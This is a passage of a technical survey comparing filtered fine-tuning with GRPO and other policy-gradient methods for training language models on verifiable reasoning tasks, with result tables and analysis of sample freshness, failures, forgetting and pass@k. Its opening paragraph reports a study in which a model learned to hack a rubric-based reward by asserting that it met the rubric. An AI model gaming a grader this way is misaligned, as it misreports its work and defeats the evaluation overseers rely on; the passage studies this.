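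The supervised stage can also make a model more likely to hack the reward during later reinforcement learning. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two models before and after reinforcement learning with a grading rubric. The first had learned from responses that a teacher wrote to satisfy the rubric, and the second from the teacher's feedback on the model's own samples. After reinforcement learning, 75.2% of the first model's responses contained suspicious phrases, such as claims to meet the rubric, compared with 1.7% of the second's. When the judge gave no credit for such claims alone, the first model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

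None of these experiments compares filtered fine-tuning with policy gradient on the same model and the same faulty reward, using equal numbers of samples and rounds. For now, the best-supported reason to expect less reward hacking from filtered fine-tuning is that developers usually run it for only a few rounds.

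## Filtered fine-tuning and GRPO on the same problems

Researchers have directly compared filtered fine-tuning and GRPO on problems with a reliable checker. In principle, both methods can produce a policy that solves every training problem the starting model solves at least occasionally. In practice, researchers stop training before that point and test the models on new problems, so any difference in scores comes from how training progressed and how well what the model learned generalises.

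### A controlled comparison

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose sampled responses are all correct or all incorrect, so it effectively selects prompts of medium difficulty. Chaudhry (2026) asked in *Is It RL or Data?* whether this selection explains GRPO's advantage over filtered fine-tuning. If it does, filtered fine-tuning on the same prompts should do as well.

A program generated the problems. Each gives a range of integers, applies a few filters and transformations (keep the even numbers, square what remains) and asks for a single integer, such as the sum or the median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. For filtered fine-tuning, Chaudhry sampled 192 responses to each prompt from the base model before training, then trained for several passes on the correct ones. GRPO ran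 for 300 steps, with eight new responses to each of eight prompts per step. Chaudhry used 27 runs to tune filtered fine-tuning and a single recipe from earlier work for GRPO.

The three sets of training prompts were 100 easy prompts, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 mixed-difficulty prompts that the base model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three random seeds, with the model always outputting the most probable next token.

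| Training prompts | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% |

The base model scored 67.3%, so filtered fine-tuning barely changed this measure. GRPO's gains were mostly on hard problems. Of the 100 hard problems in the test, the base model solved 29%, the filtered models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. GRPO sampled more responses than filtered fine-tuning on the curated prompts (19,200 against 14,016), but on the other two sets both methods sampled the same number and GRPO's lead was nearly as large.

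Chaudhry counts any response that reaches 4,352 tokens as wrong, and the GRPO models write longer responses. On the test problems, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points if every cut-off response from the filtered models counted as correct and every one from the GRPO models as wrong, so the token limit can't explain GRPO's lead. On a second test, with larger ranges and more steps than in training, between 26% and 48% of the GRPO models' responses hit the limit, which is too many to draw a conclusion.

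The experiment covers one synthetic task and one model. It used a KL coefficient of zero, so it doesn't test whether KL-penalised training and filtered fine-tuning arrive at the same policy. Chaudhry presents the result as evidence against one recipe for filtered fine-tuning, not against the method in general. That seems right, since this recipe failed to improve on the base model.

### Studies that found a smaller gap

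Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current model generated four responses to each of 1,024 prompts. Their version of RAFT then fine-tuned the model on the correct responses. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
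|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ comes within a point of GRPO on both models. It multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling, and it applies PPO's limit on how far that probability can rise. The ratio corrects for the samples going out of date and makes the loss essentially a policy-gradient loss with rewards of 1 and 0, so the comparison with GRPO is largely between two policy-gradient methods. Plain RAFT is actual filtered fine-tuning, and it trails GRPO by 4.0 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama.

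*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO reduces to a filtered, iterative form of supervised fine-tuning. When rewards are right-or-wrong and every token in a response gets the same credit, GRPO's update is a weighted sum of log-probability gradients, with positive weights for correct responses and negative weights for incorrect ones. The algebra is sound, but the negative terms take the method outside supervised training as usually understood, because a loss with negative weights has no minimum. The paper's experiments separate the effects of the positive and negative terms. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K and on Countdown, a game of combining three or four numbers to reach a target, with fresh samples throughout.

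| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Correct responses only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Incorrect responses only | 55.3% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% |
| Both, equally weighted | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

Training on correct and incorrect responses with equal weights comes close to GRPO in three of the four columns. Training on correct responses alone scores 3 to 4 points below GRPO on GSM8K. On Countdown, it scores 6 points above GRPO with the smaller model and 18 below with the larger one, and chance may account for much of such a large difference.

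So even in the studies that Chaudhry's result seems to contradict, filtered fine-tuning usually scores a few points below GRPO. The remaining question is why the gap was 8 to 11 points in one setting and mostly 3 to 4 in the others.

### How often the samples are refreshed

Chaudhry's filtered models learned only from the base model's responses, whereas the other two groups kept sampling from the current policy. Chaudhry also ran filtered fine-tuning on the curated prompts in three rounds, with each round after the first continuing from the previous round's model and training on that model's responses. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, which closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. This gain is only slightly larger than the change of up to 2.3 points that Chaudhry found when re-evaluating a model on another machine. The three-round version also trained on more correct responses and for more steps.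 GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times. Nobody has run filtered fine-tuning in this set-up with new samples at every step, so the full effect of refreshing is unknown.

Fresh samples should matter most when good responses start out rare, because a fixed batch then contains few of them and an improved policy would supply more. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested this with two artificial rewards, one for very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, and one for responses of about average length. They varied how many samples they drew before updating the model, so larger batches meant training on older samples. Fresher samples led to faster learning and shorter responses under the first reward but made little difference under the second. This fits Chaudhry's results, in which filtered fine-tuning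 kept up with GRPO on easy problems and fell behind on hard ones.

Under the first goal, fine-tuning on the best of several samples worked better with two gradient steps per sample than with one, but much more reuse made it worse. PPO did about as well with eight steps as with one, probably because its clipping excludes samples that have become too outdated.

### Learning from failures

GRPO lowers the probability of incorrect responses, while filtered fine-tuning discards them. With fresh samples, this difference doesn't change the average update, because the pass rate and the failure rate add up to 1, so raising one is the same as lowering the other. Suppose C and D are the correct answers in the four-answer example, each answer has its own adjustable score, and the policy is still the reference model. Rewarding correct samples with +1 and ignoring the rest moves the scores of A, B, C and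 D by −0.10, −0.06, +0.12 and +0.04 on average. Penalising incorrect samples with −1 and ignoring the rest moves them by the same amounts.

The noise differs, however. A correct sample of C raises C's score and lowers D's, although D is also correct. An incorrect sample of A or B raises C's and D's scores together. For a single sample, the random variation in the gap between C's and D's scores is about ten times larger when training uses only correct samples. Over many updates, this variation can by chance make the model stop producing one of the correct answers.

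Xiong and colleagues observed a similar loss of variety. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, but the entropy of its outputs fell quickly. Its progress then slowed and GRPO overtook it. Training on failures isn't the only way to slow this loss, though. When they let RAFT++ raise a token's probability by up to 28% instead of 20% before the limit applied, entropy fell less and later progress slowed less. Zhu, Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2025 experiment, which Chaudhry summarises. Training on correct samples alone raised accuracy on one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved in many attempts, while penalising incorrect samples alone often matched GRPO.

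Penalties alone fail when correct answers are very rare, because probability taken from one wrong answer goes mostly to other wrong answers. This probably explains the zeros in the Countdown columns, since the base models solved less than 0.1% of those problems.

Xiong and colleagues propose, more specifically, that GRPO gains mainly by ignoring prompts whose responses are all wrong. Removing these prompts from REINFORCE gave the largest improvement in their tests on the Llama model. Their REINFORCE used rewards of +1 and −1, so even an all-wrong group pushes the policy towards correct answers on average, and the harm from these groups probably came from noise. In another run, they subtracted the mean reward within each prompt, which also cancels the update from an all-wrong group. This did not raise the reward, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

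When samples are old, failures need more careful handling and may also be more useful. Le Roux and colleagues multiply the weight of each failure by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling, capped at 1. The push against a failed response then fades as the response becomes rare, which avoids the collapse that fixed negative weights cause. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a fixed set of its own GSM8K solutions. Training on only the correct solutions was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than training on all of them. The best results came when correct solutions carried only 10% to 20% of the total weight. They explain that training on correct samples alone keeps the policy close to the distribution that produced them, so it soon needs new samples to improve further. Chaudhry's single-round models were trained on correct samples alone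 and got no new ones, so leaving out failures could plausibly account for part of their shortfall.

The case for using failures is different when a checker can detect some errors but cannot confirm that a response is right. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, treat responses that pass such a check as unlabelled and train only against those that fail. They report that models trained this way solved more code, logic and mathematics problems within k attempts than models trained with methods that reward every pass. Filtered fine-tuning can't do this because it trains only on passes.

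### Prompt weights and training steps

Filtered fine-tuning on pooled samples weights each prompt by the base model's pass rate. In Chaudhry's mixed set, about a third of the prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses. GRPO instead weights prompts according to the current policy. On the same prompts, the share of groups with no signal rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25, mostly because the policy had mastered the easier problems. The remaining updates therefore came from problems it still sometimes got wrong.

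Chaudhry's curated set was meant to test this, but it changed which prompts were in the data, not their relative weights. Filtered fine-tuning scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the full mixed set, a difference too close to the measurement noise to interpret. Curation also removed 20 of the 34 hard prompts because the base model had failed all eight trial attempts on them. The larger draw of 192 responses contained a correct one for at least 15 of those 20, so curation discarded problems that filtered fine-tuning could have learned from. A more direct test would limit the number of correct responses per prompt, as ReST-EM does. Since GRPO gained most on hard problems, this limit looks like the most promising untested change to the baseline.

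The number of training steps probably doesn't explain the gap. On the curated prompts, filtered fine-tuning took 1,664 steps and GRPO took 300. GRPO's learning rate was five times higher, but that rate worked no better for filtered fine-tuning in its tuning runs. This conclusion is less certain for the three-round version, which inherited its settings and was not tuned separately.

These causes also interact. Refreshing the samples changes the prompt weights, because a better policy solves more of the hard problems, and it makes failed samples safer to train on. The 7.7-point gap between the three-round version and GRPO therefore can't be divided neatly among the causes.

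### What fresh samples do to forgetting

Filtered fine-tuning and GRPO may also differ in how much they make a model forget. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) traced differences in forgetting to the source of the training samples, not to the use of failures. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Their supervised baseline forgot more, but its mathematics and science data came from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so this result is little evidence about filtered fine-tuning.

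A second comparison, on the science questions, is more relevant. Shenfeld and colleagues added a method that samples from the current policy and trains only on the correct responses. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO without a KL penalty. Another method also used incorrect responses, but none of its responses came from the current policy, and it resembled ordinary supervised training. Forgetting was less closely related to KL divergence in the language models (R² = 0.71) than in the small image-classification task (R² = 0.96).

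In the image task, supervised training did best of all when its labels came from the base model's distribution restricted to correct labels. Filtered fine-tuning on base-model samples targets this same distribution. In language models, however, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that data from the initial policy alone was not enough to prevent forgetting. Generating new data from the current policy at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts) reduced forgetting substantially. The two findings can both hold if the problem is repeated training on a limited set of long responses, which a language model can partly memorise. In practice, this suggests that filtered fine-tuning needs fresh samples from time to time to keep old abilities, but not at every step.

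Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why fresh samples limit drift. It describes policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards as two alternating operations:

- **Filter.** Let q be the current policy conditioned on success, the closest distribution to it that never fails.
- **Refit.** Choose the next policy by minimising KL(q‖π).

They conclude that training converges to the policy closest to the starting point among those that always succeed. The link between the two procedures is correct for a single gradient step, as it is for reward-weighted regression. But the convergence result requires each refit to be nearly complete, with errors that sum to a finite total, whereas policy-gradient training takes only one step before filtering again. The result's assumptions also conflict, because they require every policy in the family to give every response a positive probability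 and one of those policies never to fail.

The four-answer example shows that the conclusion can be wrong. With C and D correct, one filter and one complete refit give them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and training stops there. Gradient ascent on the pass rate increasingly favours C, the more common answer, even with exact gradients. The odds of C against D grow from 3 to 1 to about 23 to 1 by the time the pass rate reaches 90%, and continue to grow without limit. A policy that always answers C is 1.90 nats from the reference model, compared with 1.61 for the filtered target. Policy-gradient training therefore stays fairly close to its starting point here, but does not find the closest solution, as the complete refits that filtered fine-tuning attempts would.

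### Reliability or new ability

Both methods learn from responses that the model already produces, so it is unclear whether they can teach it anything new. In Chaudhry's experiment, a randomly sampled response from the base model was correct 42.5% of the time on average, and GRPO raised this to between 70% and 77%. With 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, however, the base model solved 98% of them, the GRPO models about 96%, and the filtered models 94% to 96%. Chaudhry concludes that GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

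That describes the results well, but the test could hardly have revealed a new ability, because the base model left only two problems unsolved. Some of the improvement in sampled accuracy may also come from changes in how the model presents its answers. In a single run, a reward given only for stating a final answer before the token limit raised sampled accuracy to 60.3%, while accuracy when always choosing the most probable token fell to 63.7%, below the base model's.

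The wider dispute started with a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning often improves a model's accuracy on a single attempt without increasing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts, and sometimes reduces that number. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that training gets no signal from problems without a correct sample and can lose rare solutions as the policy sharpens. It also argues that outside structure, such as a planned sequence of tasks, can overcome this limit by making the reward informative again.

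*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning creates abilities. According to the paper, training on simple sub-tasks the model can already solve lets the model build long chains of reasoning that were absent before. The argument does not depend on policy gradients, so filtered fine-tuning could have the same effect. It raised pass@k for PaLM 2-L in tests by Singh and colleagues.

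Much of the disagreement is about when to say that the original model lacks an ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently. It solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, it solves the long one 12% of the time. In a comparison with 64 attempts, the ability would almost certainly look new, because the original model would have only a 0.2% chance of succeeding even once. With 100,000 attempts, that chance is 97%, and the training would appear only to have made an existing ability more reliable.
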